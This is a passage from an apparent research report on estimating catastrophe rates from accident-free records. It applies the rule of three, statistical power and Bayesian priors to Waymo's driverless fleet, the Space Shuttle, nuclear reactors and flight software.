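(Boeing's 11.64 implies about 86,000 flights instead, which would make the bounds 35 and 55.)

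The best-fitting rate went from zero to the highest in the industry, while the upper bound rose by only 58%. Anyone who had applied the rule of three on 24 July would have known that the clean record was compatible with a rate of 37 fatal accidents per million flights, three times the figure that shocked people a week later.

The crash didn't prove that Concorde was the most dangerous airliner either. AirSafe Journal also calculated 12.5 fatal events per million flights, but questioned whether this fairly measured the underlying risk, because Concorde had made far fewer flights than any other model on its list. Phillips warned against judging the MD-11 because it had not yet made a million flights, and a reader on the forum objected that Concorde had made fewer than a tenth of that number. The worst version of the 737 lost 1.25 aircraft per million flights. An airliner with that loss rate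 would have about a 10% chance of at least one loss in 80,000 flights (own calculation), so the crash is only moderate evidence that Concorde was worse.

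## How much exposure would reveal a dangerous rate

It is often more useful to choose an unacceptable rate and ask how likely the record was to include at least one catastrophe at that rate than to calculate an upper bound. This probability is the record's statistical power, 1 − exp(−*rT*) for a true rate *r* and an exposure *T*. The table's second column gives the power for four rates, using the central estimate of Waymo's exposure through June 2026. The next columns give the exposure needed to reach 80% and 95% power.

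| True rate, per system-year | Power after 2,060 system-years (Waymo) | After 10,000 | System-years for 80% power | For 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 161 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 87% | Over 99.9% | 1,610 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 19% | 63% | 16,100 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.0% | 9.5% | 161,000 | 300,000 |

The last two columns come from solving the formula for *T*. Power of 80% leaves a 20% chance of a clean record, so *rT* must be −ln 0.20, or 1.61. Power of 95% requires *rT* to be −ln 0.05, or 3.00. The rule of three uses the same 3, because the 95% upper bound is the rate at which a record has 95% power.

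Waymo's record would probably have included a catastrophe if the true rate were one per 1,000 vehicle-years, but probably not if it were one per 10,000. The lower rate would still be serious, because with about 1,550 cars driving at any moment, as in the second quarter of 2026, it would mean a catastrophe roughly every six and a half years. If that were the true rate and the fleet stayed the same size, the chance that Waymo's record would include at least one catastrophe would reach 80% after nine more years of driving and 95% after 18 more years from now.

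### The first 24 Space Shuttle flights

The Space Shuttle's complete record provides a check on this reasoning. NASA flew it 135 times and lost two orbiters, a loss rate of about 1.5% per flight. The first loss, of Challenger in 1986, came after 24 successful flights.

At the Shuttle's final loss rate of 2 in 135 flights, the chance of 24 successes in a row is (1 − 2/135)²⁴, or 70%, so the early record had only about a 30% chance of including a loss. After those 24 flights, the exact 95% upper bound on the loss rate was 11.7%, or about one loss in every nine flights. An 80% chance of seeing at least one loss would have required 108 flights, and a 95% chance would have required 201, more than the 135 the Shuttle flew.

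The final rate is uncertain because it comes from only two losses. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 5.3% per flight. The chance of at least one loss in the first 24 flights would be about 4% at the bottom of that range and 72% at the top.

### RAND's calculation for driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock did a similar calculation for deaths in driverless cars. At the time, Google's test fleet, later Waymo's, had 55 vehicles and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

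The report's benchmark is the US traffic death rate in 2013. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles that year and 32,719 people died in crashes, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. The report gives the distance driverless cars would have to drive to meet each of three standards of proof. The years in the table are for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph.

| What the driving should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) |
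|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the benchmark, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| A rate 20% better than human drivers, with 80% power | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

The 275 million miles comes from applying the rule of three, which uses 95% confidence, to the human death rate. Kalra and Paddock note that the auto industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for vehicle components, and at that level about 64 million miles would be enough (own calculation).

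Measuring a rate takes much more driving because there must be deaths to count. The margin of error, as a share of the rate, shrinks as the square root of the number of deaths grows. Reducing it to 20% takes (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths, and cars as safe as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to have that many.

Showing a modest improvement takes even more driving. If the cars were 20% safer, 5 billion miles would give only a 50% chance of demonstrating it, and an 80% chance would take 11 billion. An 80% chance of demonstrating a 5% improvement would take 215 billion. The benchmark may also change during the test. The US traffic death rate, for example, fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

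The report concludes that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" and will need other methods, such as simulation, accelerated testing and pilot studies. The mathematics is sound, but two qualifications affect how to interpret the numbers today.

Fleets have since grown. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 almost equal the 275 million that looked impractical for a fleet of 100 cars. But Waymo drove most of those miles while carrying passengers, and RAND's question was whether developers could prove their cars safe before releasing them. A companion article, RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), describes the resulting dilemma. Early release could make the cars improve faster and save more lives overall, but a crash by an immature system could cause enough public backlash to stop the industry.

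Showing a small improvement over human drivers takes billions of miles, but showing a large one takes far fewer. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is 80% below the human rate. After about 580 million miles, it would have an 87% chance of having two deaths or fewer, which would put the 95% upper bound on its death rate below the human rate (own calculation). A company whose cars are far safer than human drivers can therefore hope to show it within a few years.

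This is also why Waymo can demonstrate fewer injuries but not yet fewer deaths. Waymo explains that the uncertainty in such comparisons comes mainly from its own small number of events, since the human benchmark is based on billions of miles. More data about human drivers would therefore do little to reduce that uncertainty.

### Fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars

Waymo's driverless cars had been in three fatal crashes by late August 2026, according to Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*. In October, L.A. Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) described the same three and found that Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of them:

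- **San Francisco, January 2025.** A speeding vehicle set off a chain of collisions at a traffic light. It killed a passenger in another car and a dog, and one of the cars in the line was an empty Waymo. NBC Bay Area's *Multiple-vehicle crash in SF marks first time driverless car involved* identifies this as the first fatal US crash involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat, and Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* dates it to 19 January.
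- **Arizona, 2025.** A motorcyclist hit a Waymo and landed in the road, with fatal injuries.
- **Dallas, August 2026.** A car hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

The number could still rise. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reports a crash on 16 November that involved two Waymo cars and left one person with life-threatening injuries.

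Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles to find a statistically significant difference. It says it will compare fatal crashes separately once a power analysis suggests that the comparison could be conclusive. The arithmetic supports this reason. The table uses 300 million miles, which Waymo passed around the time of the L.A. Times count.

| Crashes counted | Number | Best-fitting rate, per 100 million miles | 95% upper bound |
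|---|---|---|---|
| Every fatal crash involving a Waymo | 3 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Only those that appear to be Waymo's fault | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

In the first row, the best-fitting rate is close to RAND's 1.09, but the data are compatible with anything from about a fifth of that to more than twice as much. To bring the upper bound below 1.09, Waymo would have to reach about 710 million miles without a fourth fatal crash.

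The second row does not show that Waymo has passed RAND's test, although its bound is already slightly below 1.09. RAND's benchmark includes all deaths, whoever was to blame, while the second row leaves out crashes in which Waymo was blameless. A fair comparison would leave out such crashes for human drivers too, which would lower the benchmark and lengthen the test.

Even the first comparison is rough. RAND's figure includes deaths on all kinds of roads. It also counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, which makes Waymo look worse than a benchmark based on crashed vehicles would.

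Waymo also has evidence about deaths that doesn't depend on mileage. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations help show how the software would handle ordinary fatal crashes, but they can't reveal a type of crash that human drivers never have.

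If 300 million miles are too few to settle whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes, they are certainly too few to measure the rate of events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

### The limits of reliability testing

Engineers faced the same obstacle with flight software long before driverless taxis. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA analyzed it in a 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Showing with 95% confidence that software meets aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours requires about 342,000 years of testing without a failure. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take about 342 years.

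Butler and Finelli considered whether developers could avoid so much testing by fixing faults as they appear and projecting the improvement forward. Such projections work while failures are frequent, but the remaining faults get rarer as testing goes on. Confirming that the trend continues down to one failure in a billion hours still takes an enormous amount of testing.

Having separate teams write several versions of the program would greatly reduce the testing needed if the versions failed independently. If each of two versions fails in one hour out of 100,000, independence means that both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Showing that each version is this good takes only 300,000 hours of testing. But programmers working separately often make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so their versions may fail together more often than this. Showing by testing that they almost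 never do would still require running the pair for billions of hours.

In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London published *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They calculated that an observer who starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, and then sees a system run for some period without failing, should give it only even odds of surviving another period of the same length. (Observers with good prior knowledge may be able to do better.)

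Littlewood and Strigini also examined other kinds of evidence, such as experience with similar products and mathematical proofs. A proof can show that a program does what its specification requires, but the specification may be wrong. They didn't deny that some programs may well be extremely reliable, but nobody has a way to demonstrate it with the necessary confidence.

Strigini has since defended RAND's conclusion in a mailing-list discussion, which Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He points out that the calculation assumes the system and its use stay the same, including the environment and the pattern of driving. The required distances are therefore optimistically short for a company that changes its software and expands into new cities during the test.

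Engineers usually solve this by depending less on the software. At Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, the computer-based protection system had a target of about one failure per 10,000 times it was needed, and a simpler system without software provides a separate way to shut down the reactor. A target like that is testable, because about 30,000 realistic simulated emergencies without a failure would be strong evidence that the system meets it.

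Mass production lets insulin pumps accumulate billions of hours of use quickly, but it doesn't add calendar time in which a failure across many pumps could appear. The central estimate for the MiniMed 780G is 410,000 system-years, or about 3.6 billion hours. If no catastrophe occurred in that time, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 0.8 per billion hours, which is better than the aviation target. But a single pump can't kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, so the only relevant failure is one that affects many pumps together, and there have been about 5.9 fleet-years in which one could have appeared.

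### Tolerable rates in other industries

Aviation's target of one in a billion flight-hours applies to each catastrophic failure condition on an aircraft, not to the whole aircraft. The European regulator's guidance on the design standard (AMC 25.1309) derives the number from the historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight-hours. About a tenth of these accidents came from the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million hours. Dividing that rate among an assumed 100 ways for the systems to fail catastrophically gives one per billion hours for each.

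The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate we would expect about two such accidents. There have been at least three, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. A count of three is consistent with that rate, so even seven decades of nuclear power can't show whether reactors meet the benchmark. Regulators therefore also use risk models built from the failure rates of individual parts such as pumps and valves, which fail often enough to measure.

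The best match for the threshold used here comes from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it proposed treating an industrial risk as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people exceeds one in 5,000 per year.

The table compares these rates with Waymo's record, counting a fleet on shared software as one installation. The aviation rows use Waymo's 18.1 million driving hours. The other two rows use a range from 1 fleet-year (counting from mid-2025) to 5.8 fleet-years (counting from September 2020).

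| Benchmark | Tolerable rate | Clean exposure needed at 95% | Waymo's upper bound, as a multiple of the tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, all systems on an aircraft | 1 per 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 1.7 |
| Aviation, one failure condition | 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 170 |
| British limit for 50 or more deaths | 1 per 5,000 years | 15,000 years | 2,600–15,000 |
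| Nuclear core damage | 1 per 10,000 reactor-years | 30,000 reactor-years | 5,200–30,000 |

The first row shows that, for catastrophes a single car could cause, Waymo surprisingly has almost enough hours to meet a standard comparable to the one for a whole aircraft's systems. For failures that affect the whole fleet, the gap is so large that changing the assumptions hardly matters. Even the whole inventory of narrow systems, with about 250 fleet-years, gives an upper bound on the failure rate that is 60 times the British limit. Treating each car as a separate installation would narrow Waymo's gap to a factor of seven, but this assumes that the cars fail independently. The true rates may still be far below the tolerable ones.

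The thresholds in AI laws such as California's SB 53 are harder to compare because they usually specify a severity but no acceptable annual probability. In their 2024 paper *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that companies state how much risk is too much, but use those limits mainly to help set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, because risk is still hard to estimate reliably. A narrow system also needs a stated acceptable rate, because without one nobody can say how much catastrophe-free exposure would be enough.

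### How fleet growth affects the bound

A longer record lowers the upper bound on the *rate*, but a growing fleet also has more opportunities for a catastrophe. The number of events that the bound permits in the coming year is:

3 × (next year's exposure ÷ all past exposure)

For a fleet that has run at constant size for ten years without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the expected number of catastrophes in the coming year is 0.3. If the fleet's exposure has long doubled every year, the coming year will contain about as much exposure as all previous years combined, so the bound is three. It stays at three each year while the doubling and the clean record continue. If exposure triples every year, the bound stays at six.

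Waymo is growing at about this speed. It drove about 3.9 million miles a week in the second quarter of 2026, and FutureSearch, a forecasting site, puts the figure at 6 million by 24 November, though this number is second-hand. Waymo's California filings allow a partial check. They show 33.3 million miles in the third quarter, which would mean about 4.7 million a week nationally if California accounts for 55% of the total. Reaching 6 million by late November would then take nearly 30% growth in about three months, which is plausible but faster than California's 18% quarterly growth.

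At 6 million miles a week, Waymo would drive 312 million miles in a year. At the upper bound of 1.1 catastrophes per 100 million miles, that would mean about 3.5 catastrophes. Six years of driving without a catastrophe therefore don't rule out, at the 95% level, three or four in the next 12 months.

This is a limit, not a forecast. If the true rate were a tenth of the bound, the expected number of catastrophes in the year would be 0.35, and the chance of at least one would be about 29%.

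The higher mileage may not last. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after they repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets. The ban also illustrates a weakness in the calculation, which assumes that next year's miles will resemble past ones. A bound that comes mostly from city streets may be too low for freeways.

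As a fleet grows, its ordinary crashes also become more visible, but not necessarily more frequent per mile. The L.A. Times found that Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025 as it put more cars on the road. More than 80% of the crashes reported there so far in 2026 caused no apparent injuries.

If Waymo does drive 312 million miles without a catastrophe, its upper bound will fall by more than half, to about 0.5 per 100 million miles. But if its mileage then doubles again, the bound will still allow for about three events in the following year. For the bound to allow for less than one event in a year, Waymo would have to drive less than a third of its past total that year, or about 90 million miles, which is less than half its mid-2026 pace.

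## Combining the record with prior knowledge

The rule of three leaves out what people knew before they saw the record, such as the fact that a chess engine can't hurt anybody. Bayesian inference is the standard way to include such knowledge. It starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible catastrophe rates before anyone looks at the record. The prior probability of each rate is multiplied by exp(−*rT*), the chance of a clean record at that rate, and the results are rescaled to add up to 100%. The new distribution, which takes the record into account, is called the *posterior*.

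A posterior gives the probability that the true rate lies below some value, which the 95% upper bound does not, but it requires somebody to choose a prior.

### A choice between two rates

The simplest prior has only two possibilities. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a class of devices causes one catastrophe per 100 system-years, and a 90% chance that its rate is negligible. The class then runs for 100 system-years without a catastrophe.

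1. If the class is dangerous, the chance of this record is exp(−1), or 0.368. Multiplying by the prior of 0.10 gives 0.0368.
2. If the class is safe, the chance of this record is practically 1. Multiplying by 0.90 gives 0.90.
3. The probability that the class is dangerous is now 0.0368 ÷ (0.0368 + 0.90), or 3.9%.

If the dangerous rate is one in 1,000 instead, a dangerous class would have a clean record 90.5% of the time, so a clean record lowers the probability that the class is dangerous only from 10% to 9.1%. Every row of the table starts from 10% (own calculations).

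| Dangerous rate, per system-year | After 100 clean system-years | After 2,060 (Waymo) | Clean system-years needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.9% | Practically zero | 240 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.1% | 1.4% | 2,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.9% | 8.3% | 24,000 |

The starting belief matters most where the record is weakest. A regulator who initially saw a 50% chance that the catastrophe rate was one in 1,000 system-years would still put that chance at 47.5% after 100 system-years without a catastrophe.

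### Gamma priors

A realistic prior covers all positive rates, not just two. A common choice is the gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a shape *a* and a prior exposure *b*. The probability density at a rate *r* is proportional to *r*^(*a*−1) × exp(−*br*). A clean record of exposure *T* multiplies this by exp(−*rT*), so the posterior is also a gamma distribution, with *b* replaced by *b* + *T* and an average rate of *a*/(*b* + *T*). If the record contains *k* catastrophes, *a* also becomes *a* + *k*.

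Roughly speaking, the prior counts as *a* events already seen in *b* units of exposure. In the newborn-screening case, Winkler and colleagues used a prior worth one false positive in 1,000 babies. Adding 13,000 babies without a false positive gave one in 14,000, which was their estimate of the false-positive rate. (They used the beta distribution, which plays the same role for separate trials.)

People who want the prior to add as little as possible set *b* to zero. The *flat prior* then has *a* = 1 and treats all rates as equally plausible, while the *Jeffreys prior* has *a* = ½ and puts more weight on low rates. For any *a* and *b*, the chance of another catastrophe-free period of length *t* is [(*b* + *T*)/(*b* + *T* + *t*)]*ᵃ*.

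| After a clean record of length *T* | Flat prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 1/*T* | 0.5/*T* |
| Value the rate has a 95% chance of being below | 3.00/*T* | 1.92/*T* |
| Chance of another clean period of the same length | 50% | 71% |
| Waymo's average rate, per 100 million miles | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Waymo's 95% value, per 100 million miles | 1.1 | 0.71 |

The flat prior gives the same 3/*T* bound as the rule of three, so saying that the catastrophe rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/*T* amounts to adopting a flat prior. The flat prior also gives a 50% chance of another period of length *T* without a catastrophe, which is the result Littlewood and Strigini reported for flight software.

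For a regulator, the risk from the next kind of system matters more than the risk from another mile of operation by an existing one. If none of the 31 deployments in the inventory has caused a catastrophe, the flat prior gives the next one a 3.0% chance of causing one, and the Jeffreys prior gives 1.6%. For the 12 deployments of learned systems, the figures are 7.1% and 3.8%. These are our own calculations, and they assume that the next system resembles the earlier ones and runs for about as long.

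Neither prior is neutral, although statisticians often call both "noninformative". Winkler and colleagues show that the choice of prior matters a lot when there are no events and hardly at all when there are many. After 20 clean trials, the 95% value is 13.3% under the flat prior, but other priors in the same family can bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

### Using what people already know

Winkler and colleagues conclude that an honest analysis needs an informative prior, one built from actual knowledge. They return to the contrast agent that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. They set its expected risk at 0.15%, the risk of the old agent, and judge that there is a 95% chance that its risk is below 0.75%. The prior distribution that fits both statements is equivalent to having observed 0.042 reactions in 28 patients.

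After the 167 patients, the expected risk falls to 0.022%, and there is a 95% chance that the true risk is below 0.11%. The rule of three gave a bound of 1.8%, about 16 times as high. Keeping the same expected risk but varying the weight of the prior from one patient to 5,000 never raises the 95% bound above 0.4%.

The fitted curve behind this apparently big improvement contains more than the two judgments. It also implies, before any patient has received the new agent, about a two in three chance that the agent's risk is below one in a million (own calculation). A radiologist could agree with both judgments and still find that absurd. A shape parameter as small as 0.042 puts most of the probability very close to zero, and a clean record cannot remove it from there.

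Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, consider the standard approaches too pessimistic and propose a way to get a single realistic estimate without choosing a prior. They choose the estimate that keeps the largest possible error small when predicting whether a future sample of the same size will have no more events than the first. After *n* trials without an event, the estimate is about 0.4/*n*.

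Quigley and Revie apply the formula with a co-author in *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed*. A hospital had two complications in about 500 feeding tube insertions, a risk of 0.4%. It then began requiring a specialist to check an X-ray each time, and the next 125 insertions had no complications. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.4%, which doesn't show whether the checks work. The new formula estimates the risk at 0.32%, and the article presents this as a sign that the risk has fallen.

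That inference is weak. If the checks had changed nothing, there would still have been about a 61% chance of 125 clean insertions in a row (own calculation). The estimate drops below 0.4% once there are more than 100 clean insertions, whether or not the new policy does anything. The formula can't show that one system is safer than another, but it is a sensible way to fill in a blank in a table. For Waymo, it gives 0.15 catastrophes per 100 million miles, close to the average from the Jeffreys prior.

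The objection to adding up worst cases is better founded. Suppose two device types each have 100 clean system-years. Adding their upper bounds gives 0.06 catastrophes a year for one device of each type. But the two rates are unlikely to both be near their upper bounds, and with flat priors there is a 95% chance that their sum is below 0.047 (own calculation). A regulator who adds the bounds for dozens of systems will badly overstate the total.

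### Reactor core melts in 1979

In the 1970s, nuclear engineers had only a short record to work with. American power reactors had run for 310 reactor-years without a core melt, an accident in which the fuel overheats and melts. The government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had estimated the rate of core melts by analyzing how a reactor could fail, and critics thought the estimate was too low. *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence* (Apostolakis and Mosleh, 1979) combined the record with the study, treating the study as the opinion of an expert whose reliability was uncertain.

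Easterling (1980), in *Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency*, sets out their numbers:

1. The worst event in the 310 reactor-years was a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. Apostolakis and Mosleh counted it as 0.03 of a core melt.
2. They represented the record, including the fire, by a gamma prior with *a* = 0.12 and *b* = 120.
3. After considering the critics, they judged that the study's most likely value was probably too low by a factor of ten. This made the expert opinion worth one core melt in 6,667 reactor-years.
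4. Adding the two gave *a* = 1.12 and *b* = 6,787, for an average of 1.7 core melts per 10,000 reactor-years.

Easterling noticed that the *most likely* rate in the posterior was 0.18 per 10,000 reactor-years, almost the same as the study's original 0.15, so the tenfold correction had practically vanished. He traced this to the prior. The most likely value of a gamma distribution is (*a* − 1)/*b*, so a prior with *a* = 0.12 counts as *minus* 0.88 core melts in this calculation, which nearly cancels the one melt from the expert opinion. Apostolakis and Mosleh had thought the prior was conservative because its average was ten times higher than 0.03 melts in 310 reactor-years.

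In *Reply to "Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency"* (1980), Apostolakis and Mosleh conceded that their prior gave too much weight to very low rates. They compared their posterior with the one that Easterling and another critic, Harry Martz, preferred. The table adds a posterior calculated for this report from the record and a flat prior, without expert opinion.

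| Core melts per 10,000 reactor-years | Most likely | Average | 95% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 310 clean reactor-years, flat prior | 0 | 32 | 97 |
| Reactor Safety Study | 0.15 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Apostolakis and Mosleh | 0.18 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Easterling and Martz | 1.4 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

The dispute changed the most likely value by a factor of eight but the average by a factor of less than two. All three estimates that use expert analysis are far below what the record alone could support.

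The record had very little influence on the estimates of core melt frequency. In *On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method for Reactor Core Melt Frequency* (1979), Martz fitted a gamma prior directly to the study's uncorrected figures, which gave *a* = 0.80 and *b* = 10,000. Adding the 310 reactor-years without a core melt raised *b* to 10,310 and lowered the average frequency from 0.80 to 0.78 per 10,000 reactor-years.

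Four decades of experience now provide a check on both corrected estimates. There have been at least three core-damage accidents in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or 1.5 per 10,000 reactor-years. The rate is 2.5 if the three reactors that melted at Fukushima count separately. The comparison is rough because it includes foreign designs, such as Chernobyl's, that the American study didn't cover, but both estimates were close. So expert analysis, discounted for optimism, was much more informative than a short record.

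The reactor case is encouraging for using priors in general, but it transfers poorly to driverless cars. The reactor analysts could build their estimate from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. A neural network has no such parts, so an expert's estimate of how often it would make a whole fleet crash together rests on much less evidence.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The contrast-agent and reactor priors went wrong in the same way. Experts made a few reasonable statements, but the curve fitted to them also implied beliefs that nobody had meant to express. *Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids this by fixing only the statements an assessor can defend, considering every prior consistent with them, and reporting the worst result.

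Researchers developed the method for systems such as nuclear protection software. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, adapted it to driverless cars, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended the analysis. Their example asks how far a fleet must drive without a death to support 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The calculation goes as follows:

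1. **State a goal.** The developers aim for a death rate 100 times lower than the human one, or 0.0109 per 100 million miles.
2. **State a prior belief in the goal.** From evidence gathered before road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the cars meet it.
3. **State a floor.** No car can have a death rate below one in 10¹⁵ miles, because a tire or an engine can always fail.
4. **Find the worst prior.** The 90% could lie anywhere between the floor and the goal. The worst place is exactly at the goal, where a clean record is least likely and so earns the least credit. The other 10% could lie anywhere above the goal. The worst place is just above the human rate, where the cars fail the test but have the best chance of hiding it.
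5. **Update.** Only two rates now remain, as in the regulator's example. The odds in favor of the cars start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. A clean record of *n* miles multiplies the odds by exp((*p* − *g*)*n*), where *p* is the human rate and *g* is the goal.
6. **Solve for the distance.** The natural logarithm of 19/9 is 0.747. Dividing this by the difference between the two rates gives 69 million miles.

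RAND's calculation required 275 million miles. Conservative Bayesian inference requires fewer with a 90% prior belief in the goal, but 476 million with only 10%. The first and fourth rows below are Zhao and colleagues' figures, and the others follow from the same formula.

| Prior belief that the cars meet the goal | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
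| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The method therefore gives the same result as RAND when the assessor thinks the goal is equally likely to be met or missed. An assessor who is already 95% confident that the goal is met needs no driving. This is logically correct, but it shows how much the result depends on the second step.

Under these assumptions, no amount of clean driving can support a claim that the cars are better than the goal. The assessor has given no reason to favor any rate below the goal, so the worst prior puts all of the 90% at the goal. A flat prior would allow such a claim after enough miles, but only by adding an unjustified belief about very low rates.

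A single death greatly increases the mileage required by the method with 90% prior belief. For a stricter claim, 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles, that method would require about 186 million miles without a death (own calculation). With one death, Zhao and colleagues calculate that it requires 3.88 billion miles. With a flat prior, one death raises the requirement much less, from about 730 million miles to 1.15 billion.

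The jump comes from the floor, the lowest rate allowed. After a death, the worst place for the 90% is at this floor rather than at the goal. A death would be almost impossible at so low a rate, so it counts almost decisively against the optimistic belief. If the floor were one death in 100 billion miles instead, the requirement would fall from 3.88 billion miles to about 1.6 billion (own calculation). The requirement therefore depends heavily on a number hardly anyone could estimate, which is uncomfortable.

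Which prior is worst also depends on the question. An assessor who wants the highest *expected* death rate, rather than the lowest confidence in a limit, should put the doubtful 10% at a different rate. Zhao and colleagues show that using the worst prior for one question to answer the other makes the result too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, find a similar problem with failure logs that don't separate false alarms from missed dangers. Even a cautious reading of such logs can make software look safer than it is.

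Winkler and colleagues, who prefer being candid to being conservative, warn against cautious inputs, such as using an upper bound as if it were the false-positive rate. Zhao and colleagues give the same warning. The two sides disagree about whether an expert can honestly supply a whole distribution. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that the conservative answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the expert's stated beliefs come closer to a complete prior.

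*Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots* also uses partial priors for one-off events such as major failures. It reports a range for the rate of these events instead of a single worst-case value.

### Belief that a system has no dangerous faults

The 90% can't come from the driving record, so Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out after long use to have no safety faults. An assessor would then lower that fraction somewhat, in case the history is unreliable, and raise it if simulated driving goes well.

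This approach works best for simple software. A driverless car can have a separate safety subsystem that checks the main software's decisions and stops the car if something is wrong. The subsystem may not need machine learning, in which case engineers can verify it by conventional methods and may have good reason to think it *fault-free*. They seldom have good reason to think that of a large neural network. Among the systems in the inventory, insulin pumps and Auto GCAS suit this approach better than Google's cooling system.

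Zhao and colleagues advise against judging safety from a fall in how often human test drivers take over from the software. That rate depends on the drivers as well as the car, and drivers who come to trust the software may intervene less often when they should.

Belief in fault-freeness has an unusual advantage over belief in a low failure rate. A fault-free system stays safe however long it runs, so a clean record always favors this possibility over the alternatives. Suppose a fleet has a 90% chance of being fault-free, and nobody knows how often it would fail otherwise. Let *u* be the chance that a faulty fleet would get through one period without a catastrophe. After one clean period, the chance that the next one of the same length is also clean is:

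(0.9 + 0.1*u*²) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1*u*)

The chance of a second clean period is lowest when *u* = 0.49, and even then it is 97.4%. A fault dangerous enough to make *u* close to zero would probably have shown up already, and one rare enough to make *u* close to one would probably not show up in the next period either. The table gives the minimum chance for other starting beliefs (own calculations).

| Prior belief that the fleet is fault-free | Minimum chance of another equal clean period |
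|---|---|
| 10% | 48% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 97.4% |
| 99% | 99.7% |

In 2022, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini based a deployment strategy called *confidence bootstrapping* on this kind of reasoning. As Salako and Muhammad summarize it, a developer deploys in stages. Before each stage, the developer uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate a lower bound on the probability of operating without a failure for a limited future period. Early stages are small to limit the risk, and each stage without a failure raises the bound for the next.

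The minimum chance of a clean next stage therefore depends on how fast the fleet grows. If we are 90% confident that the system is fault-free, the first stage has at least a 90% chance of being clean, however long it lasts. After that, if the record is still clean, a stage as long as all the earlier ones combined has at least a 97.4% chance of being clean. For a stage only a tenth as long as the record so far, the minimum is 99.6%.

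Given the same record, the chance that Waymo's next 312 million miles (about a year's driving at its reported pace) are free of catastrophes depends on the prior. It is 47% with a flat prior, 68% with a Jeffreys prior and at least 97% for someone who began 90% sure that nothing in the system could cause a catastrophe (own calculations).

Failures that hit a whole fleet at once are a problem for bootstrapping, because a small first stage has too few cars for such a failure to be catastrophic. The first stage could still reveal the fault, so the developer should count any simultaneous failure of several cars as an event, even if nobody is hurt, and stop expanding if one occurs.

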